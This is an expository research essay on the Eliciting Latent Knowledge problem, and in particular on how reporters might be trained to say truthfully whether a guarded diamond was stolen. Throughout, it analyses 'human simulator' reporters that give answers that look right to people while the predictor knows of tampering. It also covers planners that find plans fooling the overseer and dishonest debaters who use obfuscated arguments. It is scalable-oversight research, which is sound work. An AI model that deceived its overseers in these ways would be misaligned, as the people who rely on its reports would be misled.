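A reporter that combines the knowledge of a locksmith and a programmer and works through millions of combinations of software holes does not simulate any actual person. Christiano and colleagues still call it a "human simulator" in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, "for ease", as they say in a note. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* objects that the name suggests a reporter that tries to look good to people, when it actually finds answers by its own reasoning, much as a human would.

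The post supports this with a thought experiment that leaves out the predictor. Developers train an AI directly on questions paired with correct answers, using only questions that people can answer and making no mistakes. The AI could learn to predict what humans think, or it could learn to figure out the answer. The post considers the second simpler, because predicting a human's conclusion requires the same reasoning plus the extra step of attributing it to a human. Either way, the AI will fail on questions much harder than those it trained on, because its training never gave it the ability to answer them. On this view, the desired reporter differs from the others primarily in its structure, and only secondarily in its goal. It looks up answers in a predictor that has learned things from sensor data that people don't know.

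The post acknowledges that mistakes in the data change the comparison. The more human bias the answers contain, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict people. A reporter that does this is the labeler simulator, and the name "human simulator" seems right for it because it copies even the errors a particular person makes in haste.

The name seems to have misled at least one careful reader. A summary in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement describes the reporter that defeats the operator strategy as a "superintelligent human simulator", aware of tricks the operator could not conceive of and able to tell lies that observers would believe. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the reporter's own inference misses the trick. The predictor's latent state still represents the theft, so the combined system contains information that contradicts its answer, even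 though no part of it is deliberately deceptive.

The post somewhat overstates the problem when it says that a reporter reasoning for itself will hardly generalize beyond the questions people can answer. The thorough simulator is limited to the concepts in the human model, but within those it would answer many questions that no person could work through in a lifetime.

The two readings of the name can also lead to different answers. A reporter that does its own reasoning about the memory attack estimates a 1% chance of tampering, whoever the operator is. A reporter that predicts the operator's label has to account for who the operator is and why he took these actions, which is why the example involves an assassinated operator.

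Which reporters count as human simulators matters for attempts to detect them. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed to recognize a human simulator by its similarity to a model that predicts human behavior, for example by training a second model to make those predictions from the reporter's internal activity. ARC replied that a simulator could hide the similarity by doing the same reasoning in scrambled form. But *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* mentions reporters that reason for themselves with concepts unlike ours and still answer every question that people can answer. Its writer was unsure whether other people count these as human simulators. These reporters would bear little resemblance to a model of human behavior, so a similarity test could miss them even without scrambling, and they would still give wrong answers about attacks that lie outside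 their own concepts.

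## Reporters that simulate a human who has learned more science

The thorough simulator gives the wrong answer whenever a theft depends on something missing from everyone's model of the world, because people would have to learn the missing fact and could not reason their way to it.

Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science". They use the phrase broadly, to cover all the normal processes by which people change their model of the world. These include an individual reading a book, taking a course or thinking through an argument, and a society making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. In the Bayes net picture, doing science changes the net, for example by adding a variable for the electric charge in a memory cell, whereas reasoning for longer draws more conclusions from a fixed net.

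A network may learn much faster than people can, so the proposal relies on AI assistants to help people improve their understanding as quickly and as far as possible, then help one of them use it to operate the vault. Methods such as debate and amplification might produce assistants that are safe enough for this work. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods succeed and that the assistants report their findings honestly. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to the methods themselves, and he considers the difficulties that remain under this assumption the most severe.

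### What teaching the operator changes

Suppose the assistants in case D suggest an experiment. A technician reads one row of the camera computer's memory a million times and finds that the data in the next row have changed. The operator can now stage the attack himself and give it the correct label, "no".

The thorough simulator gets this label wrong because its model still lacks the effect and its estimate of tampering stays at 1%. The direct translator gets the label right if the predictor has inferred what the plan does.

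But a reporter can correct this error without translating anything. An educated simulator does best-effort inference in the model people have after their lessons. It takes the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, as the thorough simulator does. Its hypotheses also include the memory effect, so its estimate of tampering rises to 99%. Adding the effect to the reporter shortens the total description once enough labels depend on it, as with the scale under the pedestal.

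The educated simulator correctly answers "no" in cases A to D, but answers "yes" in case E because the lessons have not covered its mechanism. The developer could continue teaching, but whether the lessons ever cover case E depends on what people can learn and the resources needed to teach them.

### Gradient descent against inquiry

Predictors learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on the training data. Nobody has to understand a step for it to help. People doing science make changes that they do understand. Christiano and colleagues build their counterexample on this difference:

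1. Gradient descent and human inquiry change a model in different ways, so a given piece of knowledge may take much more computation to acquire by one than by the other.
2. A solution to ELK must be competitive, so it can use only a little more computation than training the predictor does.
3. The predictor may therefore know things that people cannot learn within this budget, even with good assistants.
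4. The labels come from people who have the best model the budget allows, so a reporter that does best-effort inference in that model matches them all.
5. A plan that works through knowledge outside that model fools this reporter.

During training, neither the people nor their assistants would find anything wrong with the reporter's answers.

The authors illustrate the difference in cost with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of folded proteins. They find it very plausible that training a model to explain step by step why a particular protein folds as it does would cost much more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. In that case, the best way to make progress in biology might be to train large networks to predict biological systems, and people might understand nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

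The teaching budget matters even if inquiry is as efficient as gradient descent. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that training a predictor takes 100 units of computation, 95 of which go into learning things people already know. If the developer can use another 10 units to teach people the rest, that is enough, because only 5 units' worth remains. But if a larger predictor takes 1,000 units and people still know only the first 95 units' worth, 905 units' worth remains, and a teaching budget of 100 units is too small.

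| Cost of learning by inquiry, compared with gradient descent | Share of the new knowledge people can learn from the smaller predictor | Share from the larger predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100% | 100% |
| The same | 100% | 11% |
| Twenty times as much | 10% | 0.6% |

Inquiry would have to be about nine times as efficient as gradient descent to cover everything the larger predictor learned. If people had to rediscover what predictors learned, they would fall behind as predictors grew. Even covering 99% of it might not be enough, because a search for plans that look good to people can find thefts that rely on the remaining 1%.

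A developer who accepted a much higher cost could teach people more, and in an emergency a government might insist on it. Christiano and colleagues keep the budget limit because they want to remove the economic incentive to use the unsafe method. If the safe method costs several times as much, someone may well deploy the unsafe one. Ideally, the researchers would like the extra cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the predictor. People could also learn alongside the predictor during its training, but Christiano and colleagues expect their counterexample to apply to such arrangements too.

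The developer could instead make the predictor itself reason in human concepts. But if prediction takes less compute with concepts humans don't use, this restriction produces a weaker predictor than a competitor could build without it.

### The builder's possible reply

The premise that some knowledge takes more resources to gain through inquiry is only plausible. Christiano and colleagues say a builder could overturn it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but they do not see how to make this argument. They also do not see how a builder could catch a breaker in a contradiction if the breaker answered "no" whenever asked whether people could learn some feature of the world by a certain method.

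To answer the counterexample, one would have to show that for every useful feature gradient descent can find, there is a series of changes that people could understand, that fits within the budget as a whole, and that ends with them knowing the feature. Copying the network would not count as learning, because people could in principle write out all of its parameters and compute its forecasts by hand without knowing what any of the numbers stood for.

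An experiment can show that people are able to learn particular things from a particular network, and how much work that takes, but it cannot establish a claim about everything gradient descent might learn.

### Teaching grandmasters what a network knows

Neural networks play chess better than any human. One of them, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge that only AlphaZero had and tried to teach it to four of the world's top grandmasters.

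The researchers first looked for the layers of the network most likely to contain such knowledge. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. The activations from AlphaZero's games covered more directions in the last layer of the main network and in the layer that feeds its choice of move, so the researchers searched those two layers.

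They treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, on a layer's activations. AlphaZero chooses moves by building a tree of possible continuations, so each position yields a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ those after *t* moves of a rejected one. For each concept they solved

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

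The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights, ‖*v*‖₁, sets most weights to zero.

Two tests then removed most candidates. The teachability test checked whether a second network with no knowledge of the concept got better at such positions after studying examples of it. The novelty test kept only concepts with information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 in every thousand.

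The grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. In one, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives the opponent time, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters seemed to find its choices more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

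This is evidence that people can learn something new from a trained network without repeating its training, as they would need to in the budget example. But it is only part of what the builder needs for the reply. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach to a network, so the result is little evidence about the ones they discarded. Some of the discarded vectors were probably noise, and some may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach. The four pupils were also among the best players in the world, and because the researchers compared them with their own earlier performance, practice may explain some of the improvement.

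Chess also gives the network and the players learning from it a common language, since both use the same board and the same definition of a win. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching machine knowledge in other fields may require a new vocabulary. They avoided needing one by relying on the players' ability to recognize patterns in examples.

Knowledge that people learn from machines also has to last. In the 2025 study *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, people solve puzzles on networks over several generations, each learning from demonstrations, and some lines of teaching include an AI. The researchers predicted that the last generation of people in those lines would still do better than the last generation in purely human ones, and that people in those lines would more often describe a counterintuitive strategy in writing. An operator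 needs to do more than repeat a demonstrated move, because he has to label plans that no one has shown him.

A more direct test would ask people to predict properties of the network. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is a function of the machine. The property could be familiar, such as whether the machine refuses to answer, or unfamiliar, such as whether a certain neuron fires. A person has learned the concept to the extent that they correctly predict its value on new examples. For instance, a model could teach people a chess concept with examples and quizzes, and they would then judge whether the concept applies to positions they haven't seen.

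This test would show whether a lesson had worked, but a labeler needs to do more than pass it. Suppose one neuron in the predictor fires exactly when the vault's camera will replay an old picture. A labeler could learn to predict the neuron perfectly from the plans without knowing that it has anything to do with the diamond.

### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is so much better than inquiry at finding good models, people could use it to improve their own. Christiano and colleagues discuss a speculative method for this, imitative generalization, which works as follows:

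1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their model of the world.
2. Train a function that takes a proposed change and returns the predictions that a person with AI assistants would make after adopting it.
3. Search the space for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible.
4. Let a person, again with assistants, adopt the winning change, operate the SmartVault and answer questions about the resulting videos.

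Step 2 needs the function because the search has to try far more changes than real people could. Step 4 needs the assistants because the winning change may be too large for one person to absorb in a reasonable time.

One way to write the score that the search maximizes is

score(Δ) = log₂ *P*(Δ) + Σᵢ log₂ Pr(*w*ᵢ | *v*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, Δ),

where Δ is the proposed change and *P*(Δ) is the probability people give it before they see the data. The sum runs over the recorded videos. Each term measures how well a person who had adopted Δ would predict the second part of video *i* from the first part and the plan.

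In case D, the change might be a rule that describes the memory effect. Suppose that people initially give this rule a probability of one in a million, which is a penalty of about 20 bits. The data contain 50 videos in which the picture froze after repeated reading of the memory. The old model gave each of these a probability of 1%, and the rule gives each 99%. The rule improves the fit by about 331 bits, so even after the penalty it scores far better than making no change.

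In case E, the search could find the mechanism that inquiry missed. An operator who had adopted it could stage the theft and label it "no", and the educated simulator would wrongly answer "yes". A reporter that did its inference in the model the search had found would match the label, but that model might contain everything the predictor knows. If so, a plan could exploit only what this reporter's limited computation missed.

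### A model without diamonds

This result depends on whether people can still use their old concepts after the change. Christiano and colleagues hope that the search would improve the human model in some places, such as the behavior of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But in the worst case, the best model contains neither concept. Or it might keep the variables but change what they mean, which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

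The penalty for implausible changes does not necessarily prevent this. Extending the invented example, suppose one candidate replaces the whole human model with an alien one, which adds a million bits to the implausibility penalty but saves two bits on every video. The table gives each candidate's score relative to making no change. The freezing videos make up the same share of both datasets.

| Change | Score with 100,000 videos | Score with 1,000,000 videos |
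|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Add the rule about memory | +13 | +312 |
| Replace the whole model | −800,000 | +1,000,000 |

Because people's doubts about a change count only once, while better predictions count on every video, the search will, with enough data, select any model that predicts better, however strange.

An operator who adopted the alien model could predict, perhaps pixel by pixel, that the camera would show a diamond in the evening. But he could not identify anything in the model that showed whether the diamond would be in the room, because he could label little besides the observations.

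Christiano and colleagues call such a difference between the basic concepts of two models an ontology mismatch. In the standard example, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, and the AI thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this very likely. If it did happen, they would expect inquiry to do unusually well, because people could track how atoms make up objects and fluids. The AI might instead use more abstract concepts than people do. For example, it might predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants.

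They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither above nor below ours and may not look like concepts to us. This worry has some basis in large language models, where people can recognize some of the internal structures but not many others. They also think it plausible that AI systems mostly think in familiar terms, and say nobody knows enough to be confident.

Chess programs offer some evidence for both views. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. These emerged during training, although the program never saw a human game. A good model of chess therefore need not discard human concepts, even when nothing in its training favors them.

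Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. They interpreted this as a drift toward alien representations in the layers that make the network stronger. But the network may instead stop encoding a concept once it has used it to choose a move. A reporter could then read the concept from an earlier layer, so the drift would not by itself prevent direct translation.

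The worst case for imitative generalization may also be avoidable if people only ever need models that they can't understand for narrow subjects. An engineer could accept an incomprehensible model of transistors and still reason about vaults in the usual way. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this possibility, just as they don't rely on extra sensors, because they want a method that works even if the most useful AI systems have broad models of the world that nobody understands.

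### Recognizing a correct translation

People can inspect a model found by gradient descent even if they could never have discovered it themselves. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that simulates our universe, with a computer to run it and software that turns the result into video of ourselves. Finding the program's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch the program run might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to people and tables. Once they found the true correspondence, it might be so obviously right that their understanding would "click into place". If people could recognize it quickly, the developer might be able to turn that recognition into a training signal for the reporter, which is why Christiano and colleagues do not give up on a competitive solution at this point.

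Codebreaking suggests when we could trust such a moment of recognition. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but about thirty letters of English text are usually enough to rule out all but the right one. A key that turns a whole page into sensible English is therefore almost certainly correct. But if the key is as long as the message, every sentence of the same length has a key that produces it, so a sensible result is no evidence that the key is correct.

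If a short rule translates the predictor's variables into "diamond", "robber" and "camera", and everything people know about these things then holds true, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The problem is harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. Christiano and colleagues consider it worst when the translation is more complex than the predictor itself, because a reporter can then easily invent the structure people are looking for.

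The human simulator is also a problem because it can give sensible answers without a complicated key, and its account of the vault will always seem to fit. To detect it, people would have to check whether its answers come from the parts of the predictor that produced the forecast.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want a description of how people would tell that a translation is correct, for any model they might receive. Nobody would have time to carry it out in full, but they want to be convinced that a team with enough time could. They call the problem of finding the right correspondence "ontology identification", and are unsure whether it makes up 50% or 5% of what remains difficult about ELK. The checks would probably include comparing the translations of different parts of the predictor and judging which translation is least likely to have made up its concepts. They think a full definition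 of these checks would be a plausible solution to ELK, but they do not have one. Without it, training a reporter on the labels people can provide may still produce the educated simulator.

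## Reporters that predict the judgment of a human assisted by AI

Besides teaching the operator new science before he starts labeling, AI assistants can help him with every question by checking details of the plan, answering parts of the question or debating the answer while he watches. With enough help, he may reach conclusions far beyond his own abilities. Each judgment could take many hours, so a developer would collect a limited number and train a reporter to predict the rest.

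### How assistants extend a judgment

Christiano and colleagues loosely describe the idea behind the main proposals as training AI systems only on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller subtasks, until a person can evaluate the smallest ones directly.

In iterated amplification, a human breaks a question into parts, and copies of a model answer them. To find out whether the diamond is still in the room, the human might ask one copy whether any action in the plan reaches the camera's computer, and another whether the shadows in the video move as they should. The human combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and in the next round the human consults copies of the improved model.

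Suppose the first model answers as well as one person would in ten minutes, and the human consults five copies of the current model each time. After one round of training, the model approximates the work of six people. After two rounds it approximates the work of 31, and after four rounds that of 781, or about 130 hours of work. Each round also introduces errors, because the model imitates the combined answers imperfectly and the human relies on that model in the next round.

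If the copying were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if he had the same machine. Nobody could build this endless tree of consultations, but Christiano uses it to define what amplification is supposed to approximate.

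Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs only one path through the tree. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers. One supports its answer with several smaller claims, the other picks the claim it considers false, and they repeat this until the dispute is about something a human can check. If an argument has a million steps and each claim splits into ten, the debate reaches a single step after six rounds, and the human checks only that step. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems this way, but the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*).

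Recursive reward modeling uses AI assistants to help people rate other AI systems. People rate an agent's behavior, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent learns to get high predicted ratings. The developer begins with a task people can rate unaided, such as summarizing the camera's logs. Agents trained on this task then help people rate agents that look for security holes in software, and those agents help people rate an agent that operates the vault.

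### Learning the assisted answer

Let *K*(*v*, *a*, *w*) be the answer that a human and his assistants reach from the video and the plan. An amplified simulator is a reporter that takes *v*, *a* and *w* from the predictor and estimates *K*. It does not have to simulate a debate or a tree of consultations, because any computation that gives the same answers fits the labels equally well.

This reporter does better than simulators of unassisted people. In case C, one assistant can check all hundred software holes. In case D, an assistant can suggest the memory experiment or may already have its result. The reporter therefore answers "no" in both cases, as it does in A and B. It still answers "yes" in case E, where by definition people have not understood the mechanism even with AI help.

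The amplified simulator also answers a different question from the direct translator. Suppose a researcher changed the variable in the predictor that records the theft but left the plan and the predicted video unchanged. The direct translator's answer would change, but the amplified simulator's would not, because the assisted human would see the same evidence. The simulator does well on cases A to D because the human gets good help, and it doesn't use the predictor's own conclusion about the diamond.

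### Assistants who see only the video and the plan

So far the assistants have had the same evidence as the human. They may reason much better than the human does, but the reporter still misses whatever they and the human together fail to establish from that evidence.

In a debate, the judge can reach the wrong verdict even when one assistant has the right answer. Suppose, in case E, that one debater is as good at prediction as the predictor and infers that actions 212 to 251 will make the camera replay an old picture. When its opponent asks why, the honest debater cannot explain in terms the judge understands, because it learned the regularity from millions of recordings. The judge hears an unsupported accusation against an ordinary-looking plan and decides that the diamond is there. Training on such verdicts discourages debaters from raising the point, and a reporter that learns from the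 verdicts will also say that the diamond is there.

The honest debater might do better by citing statistics. If people had opened the vault after fifty earlier plans with the same pattern and found it empty each time, the judge could believe the accusation without understanding the mechanism. But if nobody had discovered the earlier thefts, the records would show fifty safe diamonds and support the opponent.

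ARC's objection to debate and amplification concerns how much even ideal assistants can teach people within the compute budget. Christiano and colleagues write that there may be no viable way to train safe assistants with these methods, but for the sake of argument "we'll assume the best". How well debate works in practice therefore does not affect the objection. The report leaves most details of the assistants' training open because ARC expects the counterexample to apply to every version.

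### Assistants who inspect the predictor

The developer could also let the assistants examine the predictor's internal computation. The label becomes *K*⁺(*v*, *a*, *w*, *z*), and a reporter that uses only the video and the plan predicts the wrong label whenever the assistants find a theft in the latent state *z*. A reporter trained on these labels has to use *z*, so this approach seems to solve the problem.

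This approach works only if the assistants read *z* correctly. Suppose the predictor has one variable for "the diamond is in the room" and another for "the screen shows a diamond", and the two agree in every easy case. An assistant that mistakes the screen variable for the room variable will report that the diamond is in the room whenever the camera feed falsely shows it there, and the reporter will learn to do the same. The problem then is how the human and the assistants would recognize a correct reading.

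One of Christiano's examples in *Towards formalizing universality* is a predictor that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside it. An overseer can learn what the simulation implies about them by searching for "bridging" hypotheses, which relate low-level facts about atoms to high-level facts about people. The overseer has reason to trust a hypothesis if it explains high-level facts the overseer already has or why the simulation obeys certain constraints. Christiano hopes that this search will not be much harder than the search that found the physics, because physics that explains many high-level facts must already encode part of the correspondence between atoms and people.

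He also considers a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under many constraints and then reading off one entry. The rows might stand for propositions about the world, since the table obeys the inequalities that probabilities of related propositions would obey, but the program doesn't label them. An overseer might be able to work out a dictionary that assigns a meaning to each row. If the table describes the real world under this dictionary, that one fact explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts are good, which the overseer would otherwise have to accept as two separate facts.

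The overseer can judge whether to believe the dictionary by counting bits, as before. Suppose the table obeys 40 constraints and listing each one takes 10 bits, or 400 bits in all. A 300-bit dictionary that implies all 40 shortens the total description. A 5,000-bit dictionary does not, so the overseer has little reason to believe that it describes anything real. Christiano calls his discussion pretty speculative. He hopes that the dictionaries that shorten the description are the ones people would accept on reflection.

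To tell the two diamond variables apart in the vault example, an overseer needs facts on which they differ, such as the predicted load on the pedestal. Assistants can look for such facts if the predictor's variables are this simple, but the search is much harder if "diamond" is a complicated function of thousands of activations.

### Christiano's condition for a trustworthy overseer

According to Christiano, the overseer would have to work out everything that the trained model has worked out. He calls this property ascription universality, and *Towards formalizing universality* defines it in terms of three sets of beliefs. Let *E*₁ be the beliefs of the overseer (the human together with his assistants), meaning the overseer's answers to questions. Let *E*₂ be beliefs that someone ascribes to the model by any reasonable method. One method is to look at how the model's output depends on facts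 about the world. If the model forecasts an undisturbed room only because the camera will replay an old picture, one can ascribe to it the belief that the camera will replay that picture. Let *E* be the beliefs of whoever is deciding whether to trust the overseer, such as the developer.

The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitable property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

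*E*[*X* | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)].

Here *E*[ ] is an expected value. The condition is that the developer accepts the overseer's estimate even after learning what the model "thinks". For example, let *X* be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it is not. Suppose the developer learns that the overseer gives a 97% chance that the diamond is there, while the predictor's latent state implies 2%. If the developer then accepts the predictor's estimate, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.97, so the condition fails. It holds if the developer would still expect the overseer to be right, perhaps because the overseer has examined the predictor's reasons and found a mistake in them.

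No fixed overseer can dominate every possible model, so Christiano defines a family of overseers, one for each model. He wants each overseer to be only slightly more powerful than its model. In the idealized version, the overseer depends only on the model's complexity. For example, a debate between perfect debaters gets longer for a more complex model. In the practical version, the overseer also uses the model itself as a hint, for example by letting debaters share its weights and activations throughout training. The practical overseer's assistants can inspect the predictor.

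Even when the condition holds, a model can fool the overseer by luck, by acting on an assumption that looks silly but turns out to be true. Christiano thinks it is enough that nobody *expects* the model to succeed in tricking the overseer. This protects less well when something searches for tricks, as the SmartVault's planner does. If one plan in a million fools the overseer by luck and the search examines ten million, it will find about ten. To fix this, Christiano applies the condition to the whole process, including the search.

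If an overseer met the condition for the predictor, a reporter that accurately predicted the overseer's judgments would answer honestly about the diamond, including in case E. Christiano doubts that any real procedure can meet the condition. He thinks that none of the versions of debate and HCH he lists is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. One reason is that a human who may receive arbitrary complicated inputs is likely to behave badly on some of them. Christiano would therefore restrict the inputs, but this removes knowledge that people can use only when they see a lot at once. He worries most about computations that work without any argument a human could follow. A practical version would also need interpretability tools, or shared weights, good enough to reveal what the model has worked out.

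One commenter on the post also objected that inferring a system's beliefs from its outputs seems to run into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with inferring human preferences. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem because it does not need to settle what a system really believes. It requires the overseer to do at least as well as every reasonable ascription of beliefs. Christiano argues that adding silly ascriptions does not make this harder, because only real computation by the model can make its beliefs accurate. But the definition relies on the word "reasonable", which he calls its biggest source of informality.

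Another commenter pointed out that if the developer is thinking of a random number, the overseer would have to know it too. Christiano accepts that the definition requires this and would like to relax it. The definition's dependence on the developer's beliefs also causes problems when the developer is ignorant. A developer who knows no chemistry might expect an overseer to catch everything, while a chemist could see a disaster coming. Christiano thinks a result from such a limited viewpoint would still be reassuring, but he considers this dependence a defect of the definition.

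### Arguments too large to check

Even a well-informed debater can lose to an argument whose flaw it cannot find. Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with an example about prime numbers.

A dishonest debater could claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the candidate factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, so it can be confident that one of the ten claims is false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factor. To expose the lie, the honest debater would have to pick the right range about 300 times in a row, and the chance of guessing correctly each time is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

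A debater that reads the predictor's latent state could be in the same position. It could tell that the camera will show something false, but not which of the plan's ten thousand actions causes this. Its opponent could divide the plan into ten stretches and claim that each is harmless.

One response is to make the dishonest debater write out its whole argument so that a human could check any part, but this gives up the efficiency that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate, which changes the honest debater's task. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims. The estimator assigns probabilities to them and does not have to find the false one. The prover then says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and chooses which smaller claim to examine next. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's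 probabilities for successive claims contradict each other in the direction the prover named. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the prime number example, the estimator gives the claim "this number is prime" a probability close to zero. It gives equal probability to each of the ten ranges being the only one that contains a factor, so each claim of "no factor here" gets 90%. The prover picks a range. The estimator then gives a 90% chance that none of the ten smaller ranges inside it contains a factor, and a 1% chance to each that it does. This matches the earlier 90%, so the prover gains nothing on average. When the human checks a single number at the end, the estimator's probability is off by roughly one part in 10³⁰⁰, so the argument fails even though the estimator never found the factor.

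The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. If *d* is the number of levels of subdivision and *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

Pr(the prover's answer is correct) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

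where *η* is an error that the estimator can make smaller by doing more work. A prover that usually lies therefore earns noticeably less than an honest one. The theorem makes demanding assumptions:

- For whichever answer is correct, there is a proof that a person could check piece by piece. The theorem treats human judgment on each piece as the truth.
- Each claim splits into a fixed, small number of smaller ones. The bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with this number.
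- An honest prover can answer every smaller question that comes up.
- The argument is stable, which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε*.

The last two assumptions are needed only for the guarantee that an honest prover wins. If they fail, the protocol tends to reject true arguments but does not accept false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

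Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a stable argument. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has *ρ* = 4, so if each supporting study had a 5% chance of being worthless, the conclusion would change at most 20% of the time. Arguments that need every part to be true are much less stable. "No hole was used" is true only if each of a hundred claims about the software holes is true. With two levels of ten claims each, *ρ* is 10, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only a thousandth. The estimator's error *η* has to be smaller still, and since the bound on the estimator's work grows with 1/*η*², this multiplies the bound by more than a million. Checking the hundred holes one at a time would take less work. So the theorem helps most when a conclusion rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence, which is usually not true of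 a claim that nothing in a plan is harmful.

For a reporter, the assumption about human judgment matters most. The theorem shows how to reach the answer that follows from people's judgments of the smallest pieces. If people are wrong about a piece, for example by believing that reading one row of memory cannot alter the next, the protocol will reach the wrong answer just as reliably.

### Experiments with assisted judges

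Experiments with real judges suggest that debate somewhat improves people's judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and gave them pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The statements in one pair disagreed about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. The participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

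Other participants judged a consultancy, in which a single AI argued for either the true or the false statement and the judge could question it. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, all of which scored lower than the debaters on standard benchmarks, by varying margins. The table shows the share of correct choices for some of these groups.

| Judge | Form of help | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
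|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People voting in groups, weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy. The debate group began below that and was still wrong about two times in five afterwards. The consultancy group began ten points higher than the debate group, so the changes in the two groups' scores are not directly comparable. Part of the gain from debate may be regression to the mean, although the accuracy of the group votes, which come partly from the same participants, also rose.

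ARC's training scheme uses only questions on which the labelers are confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers in which people expressed at least 75% confidence, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all answers. Confident answers were therefore more reliable, but a reporter that learned from them would still learn a wrong answer about one time in four. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief. Its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards, while judges with a true general belief improved from 91% to 93%. These judges used the arguments to reinforce their initial beliefs. An assisted human who misunderstands cameras could do the same, though the human participants as a group improved.

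*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many judges have strong opinions. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, a kind of human simulator, reached 78.5%. But the correct answers were public knowledge that the models could have learned in training, so the result provides little evidence about questions that only a predictor could answer.

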